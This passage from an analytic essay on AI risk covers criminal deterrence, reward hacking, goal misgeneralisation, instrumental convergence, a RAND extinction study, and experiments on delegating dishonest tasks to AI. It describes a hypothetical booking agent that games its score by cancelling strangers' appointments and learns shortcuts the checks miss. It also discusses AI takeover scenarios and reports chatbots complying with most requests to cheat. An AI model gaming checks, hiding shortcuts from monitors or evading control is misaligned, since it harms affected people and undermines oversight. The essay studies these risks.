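The other half of the popular argument, that great criminals mostly escaped punishment, is largely true of political leaders. Sikkink and Kim (2009), in *Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions*, put the chance that a head of state or other official would be held accountable for past abuses at almost zero before the 1970s. Legal doctrine gave officials immunity, and many of them stayed powerful enough to block a trial. After the First World War, the victors wanted to try the German emperor, but the Netherlands, where he had taken refuge, refused to hand him over.

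The trials at Nuremberg and Tokyo after the Second World War were the important exceptions. Sikkink and Kim point out that these were possible only because the leaders had been defeated unconditionally. Over the following decades governments signed many human rights treaties, but enforcement was weak, and the regional courts that existed ruled against states rather than individuals. The political scientist Rudolph Rummel estimated that from 1900 to 1987 governments murdered more than four times as many civilians as the number of people who died in battle in all the wars of that period.

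Impunity began to decline in the 1980s, mainly because national courts started to try their own countries' officials. International tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda followed, and later a permanent International Criminal Court. British police arrested the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet in London. From 1990 to mid-2008, according to a count cited by Sikkink and Kim (2013), prosecutors brought 43 human rights cases against heads of state. Sikkink and Kim call the trend toward prosecution the justice cascade. It has not ended impunity, however. The Journalist's Resource notes that many countries still have amnesty laws, and that prosecutions have increased alongside these laws without replacing them.

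So impunity and atrocities were both common, but this doesn't prove that one caused the other, because poverty and civil war were common too. Finding out whether punishment makes a difference requires comparing places that prosecuted with similar places that did not.

### Whether prosecutions reduce repression

Sikkink and Kim made this comparison in a 2009 study of 100 countries that had moved towards democracy, emerged from civil war or come into existence since 1974. For each year from 1980 to 2004, they recorded whether a country's officials had faced prosecution for core abuses such as torture and summary execution. They scored repression from 0 to 8, based on torture, summary executions, disappearances and political imprisonment. They then estimated the effect of prosecutions on repression, allowing for democracy, war, wealth, population and the previous year's repression.

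Forty-eight of the countries had prosecuted someone. A country that began to prosecute scored 0.16 points lower on the scale in the same year, and about 0.32 points lower after five years. Going from no years with prosecutions to the maximum of twenty lowered the score by about 0.78 points in the long run. For comparison, moving from the harshest autocracy to the fullest democracy lowers it by an estimated 1.12 points. A country with no prosecutions also seemed to benefit if at least four of its neighbours had held them.

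The political scientists Jack Snyder and Leslie Vinjamuri had argued that trials can make later atrocities more likely, because a militia leader who expects prison after peace talks has a reason to keep fighting. Sikkink and Kim found that prosecutions during civil wars were not associated with more repression. They accept that people who are already guilty will try to block trials, but they expect younger officers to learn from seeing older ones in court. They cannot fully answer the objection, though, because their sample includes only countries that had been through a transition. It leaves out any dictator who clung to power because he feared a trial.

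The trials may also be partly a sign of the improvement, since a government strong enough to put its own torturers on trial may already be bringing its police under control. Sikkink and Kim tried to correct for this by first predicting which countries would prosecute and then using the predictions to estimate the effect. The result held up, but the correction depends on how accurate the predictions were.

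More surprisingly, they found that repression also fell after truth commissions, which investigate past abuses but punish nobody. It fell by 0.19 points at first and by 0.43 points in the long run, slightly more than after a first prosecution. Fear of prison alone would not explain this, and Sikkink and Kim conclude that shame and public standards matter along with punishment. Kim and Sikkink (2012), in *How Do Human Rights Prosecutions Improve Human Rights after Transition?*, later found that the process of prosecution itself, and not only conviction, is associated with improvement. These findings give the third premise some support, since holding officials to account probably does reduce later abuse. But the effect is modest, and exposure may account for much of it.

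### The chance of being caught

Most criminals who use AI will be more like swindlers than dictators, so research on ordinary crime is at least as relevant. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed this research in 1998. According to Sikkink and Kim's summary, he found that the evidence that punishment deters crime had become much firmer over two decades, but that deterrence depended mostly on how likely people thought arrest and punishment were. Harsher sentences, including the death penalty, had not been shown to have the same effect. In a 2013 review, Nagin focused more narrowly on the chance of being caught.

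The chance of being caught for a crime online seems to be very low. In 2018 the Washington think tank Third Way estimated that about 3 in 1,000 cyber incidents reported in the United States led to an arrest. The estimate is rough, predates today's AI systems and excludes unreported crimes. Many attackers also work from countries that will not extradite them.

Courts have convicted some people who used AI to commit crimes. In 2024 a Tokyo court gave a suspended sentence to a man with no technical background who had used generative AI to write a computer virus. That year an English court sentenced a man to 18 years in prison for offences that included using AI to turn photographs of real children into abuse images. But in 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted a political consultant who had arranged phone calls to voters in an imitation of Joe Biden's voice. Prosecutors can therefore use existing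 laws against people who misuse AI, but these cases don't show how likely such people are to be caught, because nobody knows how many others escaped notice.

### Crime as a calculation

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed treating crime as a choice like any other. In a simple version of his model, a person offends when

gain − cost > chance of punishment × penalty.

Suppose a fraud would bring in 10,000 dollars, and preparing it takes time, skill and equipment worth 8,000. The chance of punishment is 5%, and the penalty is as bad for the fraudster as losing 100,000. He would gain 2,000 before any penalty, but the expected penalty is 5% of 100,000, or 5,000, so on average he would lose the equivalent of 3,000.

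Now suppose that AI writes the messages and clones the voices, and the cost drops to 1,000. The fraudster stands to make 9,000, and the expected penalty is still 5,000, so the crime pays, even though neither his greed nor the policing has changed. To deter him again, the chance of punishment would have to rise above 9%, when previously anything above 2% was enough. In the formula, raising the penalty above 180,000 would also deter him, but Nagin's reviews suggest that in practice this would work less well than catching more people.

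The example counts against the premise that AI adds capability but no danger of its own. The fraud is plainly misuse, and the fraudster deserves the blame, but he would not have committed it without AI. A tool that makes crime easier can increase the amount of crime even if the number of wicked people does not grow.

The model leaves out a great deal. If the chance of punishment were 0.3%, as Third Way's estimate suggests for cybercrime, the expected penalty would be only 300, and the fraud would have paid even at the old cost of 8,000. Anyone able to commit such a fraud should then already be doing so, but most are not. Some have a conscience, and others have a job and a reputation to lose. Research suggests that deterrence works better on people with more of a stake in society. Character therefore still matters, because it helps determine who makes the calculation at all.

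People also act on their own estimate of the chance of arrest, which may be badly wrong. AI could change the other numbers in the formula too. Banks can use it to spot fraud, which makes fraud harder or arrest more likely, while criminals can use it to cover their tracks. The formula is also of little use for predicting the behavior of people who are not after gain. A fanatic who thinks his cause is worth dying for may ignore a penalty that would deter a swindler.

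Every form of deterrence works on someone deciding whether to do wrong. When the shop's agent marks unanswered complaints as resolved, nobody has decided to cheat the customers, so a higher chance of arrest can't change anyone's mind. Fear of prosecution might make executives more careful, as those who propose prosecuting them hope. The penalties developers use in training an AI system are a separate matter. The history of crime and punishment can help us estimate how much misuse to expect, but not how much harm AI will do that nobody chose.

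## How an AI system could cause harm that nobody intended

Even if everyone at the company is conscientious, the shop's agent can learn during training to mark unanswered complaints as resolved, without any programmer telling it to. In training, a developer sets tasks, scores the system's attempts and adjusts its numerical weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. HSToday, a news site on homeland security, points out that such systems develop their own strategies for meeting an objective, and that the objective can be "mis-specified, learned incorrectly, or executed in unexpected ways".

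### Scoring the wrong thing

People often can't measure what they want from a system, so they score it on a proxy, something easier to measure that usually goes with what they want. For example, a shop that wants its customers' problems solved might count complaints marked "resolved". The proxy works while solving problems is the only way to raise the count. It fails once the system finds another way, because both ways earn the same score. Asking people to rate the system's answers doesn't remove the difficulty, since they sometimes give high ratings to confident but wrong answers.

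Suppose a company trains an agent to book appointments with medical specialists. The honest method, looking for free slots and joining waiting lists, succeeds 20% of the time. The agent can also exploit a flaw in a clinic's software to cancel a stranger's appointment and take the slot, which succeeds 90% of the time. An attempt scores one point if the patient gets an appointment and zero otherwise, so the honest method earns 0.2 points on average and the shortcut earns 0.9.

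In one simple kind of training, the company runs 1,000 attempts, keeps the successful ones and trains the next version of the agent to imitate them. Suppose the first version uses the shortcut in 50 of its 1,000 attempts. About 45 of these succeed, along with 190 of the 950 honest attempts. The shortcut's share rises from 5% of the attempts to 19% of the examples that the next version learns from. If each version copies its examples faithfully, most attempts will use the shortcut within a few rounds.

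| Version of the agent | Attempts that use the shortcut | Patients who get an appointment |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 24% |
| Second | 19% | 33% |
| Third | 52% | 56% |
| Fourth | 83% | 78% |
| Fifth | 96% | 87% |

A manager who looks only at the last column will be pleased, because the score doesn't include the appointments the strangers lost. The patients wanted appointments, the company wanted satisfied patients, and nobody meant to harm the strangers.

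Real training methods are more complicated, but many of them also strengthen whatever succeeded, and they can strengthen only what the system has tried. If the first version had never cancelled anyone's booking, the table would show 0% in every row. If a developer starts with a system that reliably leaves other people's bookings alone, a flawed score may therefore do no harm, at least until one attempt among millions finds the shortcut of cancelling a booking.

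### Punishing the shortcut

Now suppose the company finds out and adds checks that catch the shortcut 10% of the time, whether or not it succeeds. Call the reward for an appointment *r* and the penalty for a detected shortcut *P*. The shortcut now earns 0.9*r* − 0.1*P* on average, and honesty still earns 0.2*r*. Honesty scores better only if

0.2*r* > 0.9*r* − 0.1*P*, which means *P* > 7*r*.

For the shortcut to earn less than honest work, the penalty has to exceed seven times the reward. A penalty equal to the reward would still leave the shortcut earning 0.8*r*, four times what honest work earns. The penalty would have to exceed 70 times the reward if the checks caught only 1% of shortcuts, and 1.4 times if they caught half.

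An enormous penalty would fall on some honest attempts, because checks make mistakes. Suppose they also wrongly flag 5% of honest attempts. The penalty must then exceed 14 times the reward, and at that level both methods lose, on average, half the points a booking is worth. An agent would do better by refusing every request, which scores zero. Improving the checks would help the company more than raising the penalty.

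This is the same calculation as in Becker's model of crime, but the penalty works differently. A fraudster who decides against a fraud has thought about prison beforehand, and he is still as greedy as he was. The booking agent doesn't have to foresee the penalty, which changes its weights afterwards. Training it this way is more like breeding only from dogs that don't bite.

In some ways the developer has an easier job than a court, because it can impose any penalty without injustice and repeat the same temptation ten thousand times. If training goes well, the agent will leave strangers' bookings alone even when nobody is checking, whereas a deterred criminal may offend again when the police leave.

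But the penalty applies only to shortcuts that the checks detect. Suppose there are two ways to cancel a stranger's appointment, one that the checks detect half the time and one that they detect only 1% of the time because it leaves almost no trace. With a penalty of ten times the reward, the first loses 4.1*r* on average and the second still earns 0.8*r*, so training favours the second. Training can therefore remove the detectable shortcuts and leave the hidden ones without the agent planning to deceive anyone, whereas criminals plan how to cover their tracks.

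### A goal that fits only the training cases

The penalties usually stop when training does, and the agent's behaviour then depends on exactly what it learned. Even a perfect score doesn't show which rule the agent learned, because many rules can fit the same training cases. Both "never cancel a stranger's appointment" and "never cancel a stranger's appointment in this clinic's software" fit all the booking agent's training. If a second clinic signs up, only the first rule forbids the agent from cancelling strangers' appointments in that clinic's software.

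An AI system can keep its skill in a new situation but pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Lauro Langosco and colleagues produced it by training an agent on a video game in which the coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, as skilfully as before.

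Unlike the booking agent's score, the game's score was correct, since it rewarded getting the coin. More varied training would have fixed the problem, and developers vary their training for this reason. But they can't include every situation, and they can't safely stage the ones they worry about most, such as a real opportunity to shut down a power grid. They have to simulate them, and a rule that works in the simulation may fail in the real situation.

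People disagree about how much this matters. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training will give very capable AIs strange goals, with fatal results. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, answers that an AI with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter". This seems right, and it is easier for developers to achieve than instilling human values perfectly. But a developer who relies on it has to know in advance which inputs will matter. Nobody at the booking company, for example, had thought about the second clinic.

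### Why different goals might call for the same means

A third argument tries to connect unintended goals with catastrophe, which the two mechanisms so far do not imply. Steve Omohundro set it out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence* (2014). A system will usually achieve more of its final goal, whatever that goal is, if it stays switched on, has more resources and keeps the goal from being changed. A capable enough planner would therefore tend to seek these things even if nobody had trained it to. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence.

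*AI 2027*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, describes a superintelligent AI that cures most diseases and ends poverty while it covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Then it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, without hating them, because it needs the space and the remaining humans have become "too much of an impediment". The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) quotes the scenario in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* to criticise it.

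Alexander Turner and colleagues gave part of the argument a mathematical form in 2021. In a simple example, a system can end up in one of four final states. If it lets someone switch it off, it gets the first, and if it stays on, it can choose among the other three. If its goal is picked at random, so that each state is equally likely to be the best one, staying on is best for three goals in four. Turner and colleagues proved similar results for a broad class of simplified environments, showing that for most goals the best policy keeps more options open.

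The proof is sound, but it counts goals as if they were picked at random, and developers don't choose goals that way. They can train a system to accept being switched off, in which case the three-in-four figure doesn't apply to it. The theorem also describes perfect planners, which real systems are not, and Turner himself has warned against using it to predict what trained systems will do.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test Bostrom's version of the argument. He found that a rational agent, even one with randomly chosen desires, leans towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more options later. But he found no such leaning towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the argument supports the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

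Arepo (2026) goes further in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*. The writer, who is pseudonymous and disclaims any expertise, thinks the concept is too unclear to have predicted anything, and that on its best reading it predicts the behaviour of today's AI badly. Arepo also complains that people who worry about AI still rely heavily on the idea, including to explain the attack on Hugging Face.

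The first complaint seems too strong. "A system with this goal will do better if it isn't switched off" is a clear statement, and it is true for many goals. But predicting what a particular system will do also takes evidence about how training shapes behaviour. Without that evidence, developers can use the argument to decide what to test for, but not to estimate a probability. If Arepo and Gallow are right, predictions of an AI takeover lose much of their support. The example of the booking agent that cancels appointments holds either way, because it doesn't rely on instrumental convergence.

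### Wants and off switches

Pinker has long objected that people who fear AI project human ambition onto it. In a forum discussion, *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, readers cite his remark about an intelligent tool developing "an alpha-male lust for domination" and reply that he has missed the argument from instrumental convergence. Pinker is right that intelligence doesn't bring ambition with it. Evolution gave people a desire for power, and no such process shaped AI. But the booking agent had no desires, and strangers still lost their appointments. A system can do damage just by behaving as if it had a goal over enough steps.

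SE Gyges (2026) makes a more practical objection in *AI Isn't That Dangerous*. People can unplug AI, which always depends on them for electricity, hardware and maintenance. AI also mostly does what its users tell it to do, and more capable systems are better at working out what people mean. When something goes wrong, the cause is usually bad instructions. Gyges writes that even the agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 had been told to hack and "just hacked into the wrong things".

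Much of this is true of today's systems, and it counts against the more lurid stories, but it is less reassuring about ordinary unintended harm. The booking agent also did what its instructions said. No instruction lists everything the person giving it would object to, and people get by with short instructions because they expect whoever receives them to fill in the rest. A more capable agent may fill it in better, but it can know what someone wants without having been trained to do it. An agent might correctly predict that the cancellations would appall the company and still make them if its training had rewarded doing so.

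An off switch works only if someone notices the problem in time. Gyges accepts this, describing so-called rogue AIs as ones that people forgot to turn off or weren't watching. Gyges recommends supervising AI as society supervises airlines, pharmacists and banks. The proposal is sensible, but it partly undermines the case against worrying about the machine, since aviation authorities inspect aircraft even when nobody suspects the pilot of intending harm.

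### RAND's study of extinction

Gyges's point about electricity and maintenance matters most for the worst outcomes, because an AI that killed everyone would also lose the people who kept it running. In May 2025 RAND published a study of whether an AI could kill everyone anyway, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

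Nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill everyone, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People live too far apart for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The resulting nuclear winter would also be unlikely to kill all the survivors.

The team took disease more seriously. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. But someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected, and an AI could help spread it quickly around the world. It would then have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

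The third scenario was deliberate heating of the planet, a form of geoengineering. Speeding up ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would leave nowhere habitable. The RAND report, as quoted in The Sociable, calls this "a true extinction threat" but notes that it is unclear how AI would help bring it about.

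Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things, and that without any one of them it would fail:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going after human society had collapsed.

Vermeer judged that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, and the report found extinction implausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". That actor may be the AI, so the finding doesn't show that the greatest harms need a person who wants them, although Hiltzik used the study to support that premise. The first of the four capabilities on the list is an objective that the AI has somehow acquired, and Vermeer thinks that someone could build a system with all four, "perhaps even unintentionally".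 The people it persuaded to help might not know what they were helping with. The study gives good reason to think that extinction would require purpose and human help, but the people who helped would not have to be wicked.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* makes the sharpest reply. It argues that loss of control would come first, and that an AI which already ruled could order one part of the population to kill another, as governments have done in past genocides, and could take billions of years to finish. This answers RAND's point about isolated communities, which are a much smaller obstacle to an AI that can wait. But the reply doesn't explain how the AI would come to rule, and RAND's requirements of physical control and human helpers would be hard to avoid at that stage too.

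Vermeer's team at RAND also set a very high threshold. It counted only human extinction, so a nuclear war that killed nine in ten people would not have qualified. Faulty AI doesn't have to be capable of killing everyone to do serious harm.

Forecasters often put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10%, Vermeer writes, but his team doubted that such predictions help anyone make policy or reduce risk. According to Pinker, the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, has given figures between one in five and one in three. Hollis Robbins's satirical piece *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026) quotes Pinker's description of such numbers as "moods with decimal points". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to work out the odds, and that people who give them don't all mean the same thing by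 "doom".

These doubts seem justified, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, but they don't show that the risk is small. In *Nature and the machines*, a response to an editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, Huw Price and Matthew Connelly argue that anyone dismissing a danger has to consider what would happen if they were wrong. Their argument supports taking precautions, but it doesn't support any particular estimate of the risk or establish how much to give up for those precautions. Vermeer would not give up AI development, because people care about its benefits. He favours safety research, even for those who doubt that AI could cause extinction, along with fewer nuclear weapons, limits on potent greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics. The last three measures would also hinder a human attacker.

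### Accident, misuse and structure

Separating misuse from misalignment may seem pointless if the same precautions work against both. Several writers have criticized the distinction, though for different reasons.

In 2019, analysts sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents, and counted harm from any unintended behaviour by a system as an accident. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, and both suggest changing one person, either a malicious user or a careless engineer. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that this division left out situations in which changing any one person would leave the risk about as high as before. They proposed a structural perspective for these situations. After an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set it off.

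AI could cause harm by changing the situation in which people make decisions, as railways may have done in 1914. On one interpretation, which historians still debate, interlocking train timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into the First World War. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. AI might have a similar effect by making it easier to track missiles and submarines. A government that feared losing its nuclear weapons in a first strike would then be under pressure to use them early, even if its intentions were defensive and no AI took part in the fighting.

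They also ask how the situation affects the way people build and use AI. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of cutting their unit. They were careless with other people's lives, and better engineers might have left the brake on. But anyone in their jobs would have felt the same pressure, so replacing them would not have removed the risk.

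In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for "existential risk"), the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) also objects to this division on moral grounds. He argues that calling a disaster an accident excuses developers who should have known better, while calling it misuse suggests a villain who got exactly what he wanted. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept a small risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. Krueger thinks that most of the risk of extinction from AI is structural, like climate change, and that dividing it into accidents and misuse hides this.

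Rob Bensinger defended the division in the discussion below Krueger's post. In his view, it depends on whether the developers intended the harm the AI did. If someone tries to use AI to become a dictator and can't control it, Bensinger counts the disaster as an accident, because the person's goal makes no difference if the AI won't pursue it. He also disliked the suggestion to call such cases "recklessness". He thought researchers would conclude that there was nothing to worry about because they didn't feel reckless, when they should be examining the AI.

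Much of this dispute is about the word "accident". Steven Byrnes, another participant, pointed out that people are often blamed for accidents, and that the official inquiry into the one at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station, blamed many people. Rohin Shah added that "structural" may excuse people more than "accident" does, since it suggests that nobody in particular did wrong. Both are right about ordinary usage. Krueger's worry is easier to address if we describe the machine and the people separately, since an agent can be misaligned and its developer also negligent.

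His point about structure still holds after this change of vocabulary. Byrnes himself gave a good example, in which the generals of two countries each order an AI to win a war, both AIs do what the generals want, and the fighting between them kills everyone. Byrnes counted this as neither misuse nor an accident. Krueger replied that the designers hadn't intended the outcome either, because an intention is an incomplete specification. On this view, "win the war" is a proxy much like "complaints resolved", and a system can satisfy it in ways that the person giving the order would hate.

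Even so, Byrnes had a practical reason for keeping some distinction between harm that people wanted and harm that they didn't. When he talks about an AI that kills everyone against its owners' wishes, he finds that listeners assume the owners ordered it to, even after he has corrected them many times. The popular argument about wicked users makes the same assumption, which would be harder to notice without the distinction.

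In *Misalignment and misuse*, Katja Grace (2020) asks whose values a bad outcome reflects, and gives an example where it reflects those of more than one party. Bob is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy and will make his company thrive. He suspects that if many companies buy such systems, the systems will control everything in a few hundred years and will care about nothing except keeping certain businesses nominally successful. He buys it anyway, much as companies buy petrol vehicles while expecting climate change to be a catastrophe. The result satisfies the AI's strange values, but it happened because people like Bob knowingly chose it. Grace concludes that Bob and the AI "chose it together", and considers this a natural way for an economy to destroy the future.

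She calls Bob a misuser, but the word doesn't quite fit, because he doesn't want the harm and only minds it less than losing his business. The counterfactual tests give a clearer result. If Bob alone had declined, his competitors would still have bought the systems, and the future would have been no better. If the systems had done only what their buyers wanted, Bob would have had his thriving company without the universe filling up with pointless companies. The harm is therefore misalignment, and competition explains why no single buyer could prevent it. The example still weakens the idea that decent people would be safe, because Bob isn't wicked and most readers have probably made a smaller version of his choice.

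The most radical proposal is to drop the division between misuse and misalignment altogether. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he did at OpenAI, Richard Ngo (2024) argues that the division made sense while AI systems were tools. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of what people can.) Once they are agents, a person misuses one by telling it to go and do something on its own, and from then on it behaves much as a misaligned agent would. He says the two cases differ only in "the very first bit", when the person gives the instruction.

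Ngo supports this with pairs of similar technical problems. Developers use many of the same tools to monitor users for misuse and models for misalignment. An attacker can plant a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently on certain inputs, and this is hard to find for the same reasons as a model that behaves well only until some condition arises. An AI that secretly sends another AI a message to make it misbehave is acting much like a human user who persuades a model to ignore its safeguards.

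Ngo also thinks that, for governments, an actor's size matters more than whether a human or an AI is in charge. Armies have built most of the worst biological weapons, although people usually discuss these weapons as a problem of terrorists, who might make them with freely available AI models. Armies will have capable AI whether or not anyone publishes it, so someone worried mainly about armies might even want more open models, to help with defence. Ngo therefore proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for any group of humans and AIs that tries to seize power illegitimately. Outsiders often won't know who is in charge of such a group, and he thinks they mostly don't need to know.

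People trying to stop an attack that is under way may not need to know whether anyone intended it. A bank can block a suspicious transfer without knowing whether a thief ordered it or an AI agent chose it as a way to reach some harmless goal. The police need to know because they can arrest a thief, and the prospect of arrest may deter others. The developer also needs to know, because it can close a thief's account but would have to retrain the agent.

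## Experiments on how people behave when AI does the work

When an AI agent cheats, its training may have rewarded a shortcut, or its user may have wanted the result and preferred not to say how to get it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied the user's role. Its 13 experiments gave ordinary people small incentives to cheat and compared what they did themselves with what they asked other people or machines to do for them.

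### Reporting dice through a machine

The researchers began with a standard test of honesty. Each participant saw ten die rolls and reported them for money, at one cent per spot. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten sixes earned 60. The 597 people in the first study roughly matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. One group reported the rolls by hand. The others left the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways:

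- With explicit rules, the participant entered the number that the program should report for each face of the die.
- With example data, the participant chose one of three sets of past reports for the program to learn from. One set was honest, one was sometimes too high, and one was all sixes.
- With a broad goal, the participant set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

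In a second study of 801 people, participants in the program groups could choose to report by hand instead. About half used the program, and their results were almost the same.

| How participants reported | Stayed honest | 95% interval, first study | 95% interval, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | about 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| Explicit rules | about 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Example data | about 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
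| Broad goal | about 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

The result for explicit rules is the hardest to explain away. To cheat, a participant had to enter a false, higher number for at least one face of the die, which is as plain a lie as reporting a false roll by hand. Yet about one in four people cheated to some degree when writing rules, compared with about one in twenty when reporting by hand. Köbis and colleagues hadn't expected this. One reason may be that someone writing rules has to lie only once, rather than at each roll.

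The result for the dial needs more caution. People didn't set it at random, but the share who looked honest was close to the 14% or so that random choice would have produced, since only one of the seven positions counted as honest. Among those who cheated, between a third and a half chose maximum profit, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research. Random choice would have produced one in six. The results also held up when the researchers changed the dial's labels. Still, someone who chose a middle position may have considered it a sensible compromise, without picturing a program that makes up numbers. That would be careless rather than dishonest, and the experiment can't fully separate the two.

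### Who carries out a dishonest request

A third study tested instructions in ordinary language, which is how people mostly instruct today's AI. In it, 390 participants wrote instructions for a human assistant and for a chatbot, each of which would report die rolls for them. By the participants' own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. Outside readers judged that 40% did. Participants did not ask the chatbot to cheat noticeably more often than they asked the human assistant.

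People cheated most when they could ask for a result without saying how to get it. A manager has the same excuse when he tells his human sales staff to hit a target and not to tell him how. Having a machine as the helper did not in itself make people ask for more cheating.

Human and machine assistants differed much more in how often they complied with dishonest requests. The researchers recruited 975 people as assistants and offered them a bonus for carrying out the instructions as intended. When told to cheat fully, 42% of the human assistants complied, while OpenAI's GPT-4 complied 93% of the time. The researchers also gave several models 55 of the fully dishonest requests. GPT-4, its successor GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of them, and Meta's Llama 3.3 with 79%.

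A fourth study used a tax-reporting task instead of dice. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, 35% of which went to the Red Cross. This time they asked machines to cheat slightly more than human assistants, telling machines to declare 82.9% of the income on average and humans 85.0%. When instructed to cheat fully, human assistants declared nothing in 26% of cases and GPT-4 in 61%.

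In Köbis and colleagues' study, only 35% of the human assistants given these requests declared the whole income, the same share as for GPT-4. Another 39% declared part of it, compared with 4% for GPT-4. Many people who disliked the request cheated a little instead of refusing. Even so, someone planning a large fraud would get less of what he wanted from the human assistants than from GPT-4.

The researchers also tested three messages meant to make the models refuse. One was a general reminder about fairness, another said that misreporting in the task was dishonest, and the last flatly prohibited misreporting. They put each message either in the system prompt, which holds a deployer's standing instructions, or at the end of the user's request. In the dice task, GPT-4 became mostly honest with any of the messages in either place. The other three models became mostly honest only when the prohibition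 came at the end of the user's request. In the tax task, all three messages worked fairly well at the end of the user's request, except on Llama.

This is a problem for deployers, because a ban on misreporting dice rolls doesn't prevent false invoices, and nobody can list every way to cheat in advance. However, all four models are several generations old, so their compliance rates are a poor guide to how often current models would agree to cheat.

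### What the dial does to the claim about character

In the first study, the researchers assigned people to groups at random, so each group should have had a similar mix of characters. Yet the share who stayed honest ranged from about 95% to about 15% across the groups. As in Milgram's laboratory, people behaved differently when the arrangements changed. This counts against the idea that AI does damage only when wicked people use it.

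A defender of that idea could reply that people were already dishonest and the dial only revealed it. This may be partly true, since the program did what people set it to do. But if 85% of the public count as wicked once cheating becomes comfortable enough, the wicked are not a small group who could be kept away from AI.

A better objection is that the stakes were tiny. Someone who lets a program cheat researchers out of an extra 25 cents may never let one steal from a pension fund. Cheating in the dice task correlates with dishonesty elsewhere, such as dodging fares on public transport, but that is far from serious crime. Character also mattered, because some people stayed honest even with the dial.

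In Becker's model of crime, the discomfort of lying can count as one of the costs of a fraud. A vague instruction reduces that discomfort, much as a cloned voice reduces the effort of deceiving a grandmother. Köbis and colleagues expect more dishonesty as AI agents spread, "not out of malice" but because the moral and practical barriers are lower. The user is still at fault, but whoever designed the screen with the dial also influenced how much people cheated, without cheating anyone themselves. The researchers advise designers to avoid screens that let people claim they didn't know what the machine would do. They also suggest always giving people the option to do the task themselves, which 74% of participants in the language and tax studies said they would prefer in future.

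### Later work on delegation

In 2026, other researchers mostly discussed these findings or built theories on them rather than repeating the experiments. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) predicts that dishonest behaviour will probably increase as people delegate more to AI, partly because current AI systems are designed to please their users.

*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) gives a more mixed picture, in which delegation encourages dishonesty in some settings and helpful behaviour in others. It cites Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022), who reported in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* that people cooperated more when artificial agents played for them. In that game, group members must together contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. A player who holds back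 may therefore lose along with everyone else, whereas the cheats in the dice task risked almost nothing.

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats the spread of each kind of AI agent as the result of people choosing to adopt it. People may not choose honest agents. In a further experiment by Köbis and colleagues, participants saw how various people and machines had reported dice rolls, and preferred the dishonest ones as helpers. A company that sells an agent that refuses to cheat could therefore lose customers to a rival, even if most of those customers would never lie themselves.

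### Trials of what AI enables people to do

Someone who wants to do serious harm also has to be capable of it. Researchers use uplift trials to measure how much AI helps. They randomly give some volunteers access to AI, limit the others to the internet, and set everyone the same demanding task. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes two early trials, an OpenAI study of GPT-4 with 100 participants and a RAND exercise in planning biological attacks. Neither found that AI gave a statistically significant advantage.

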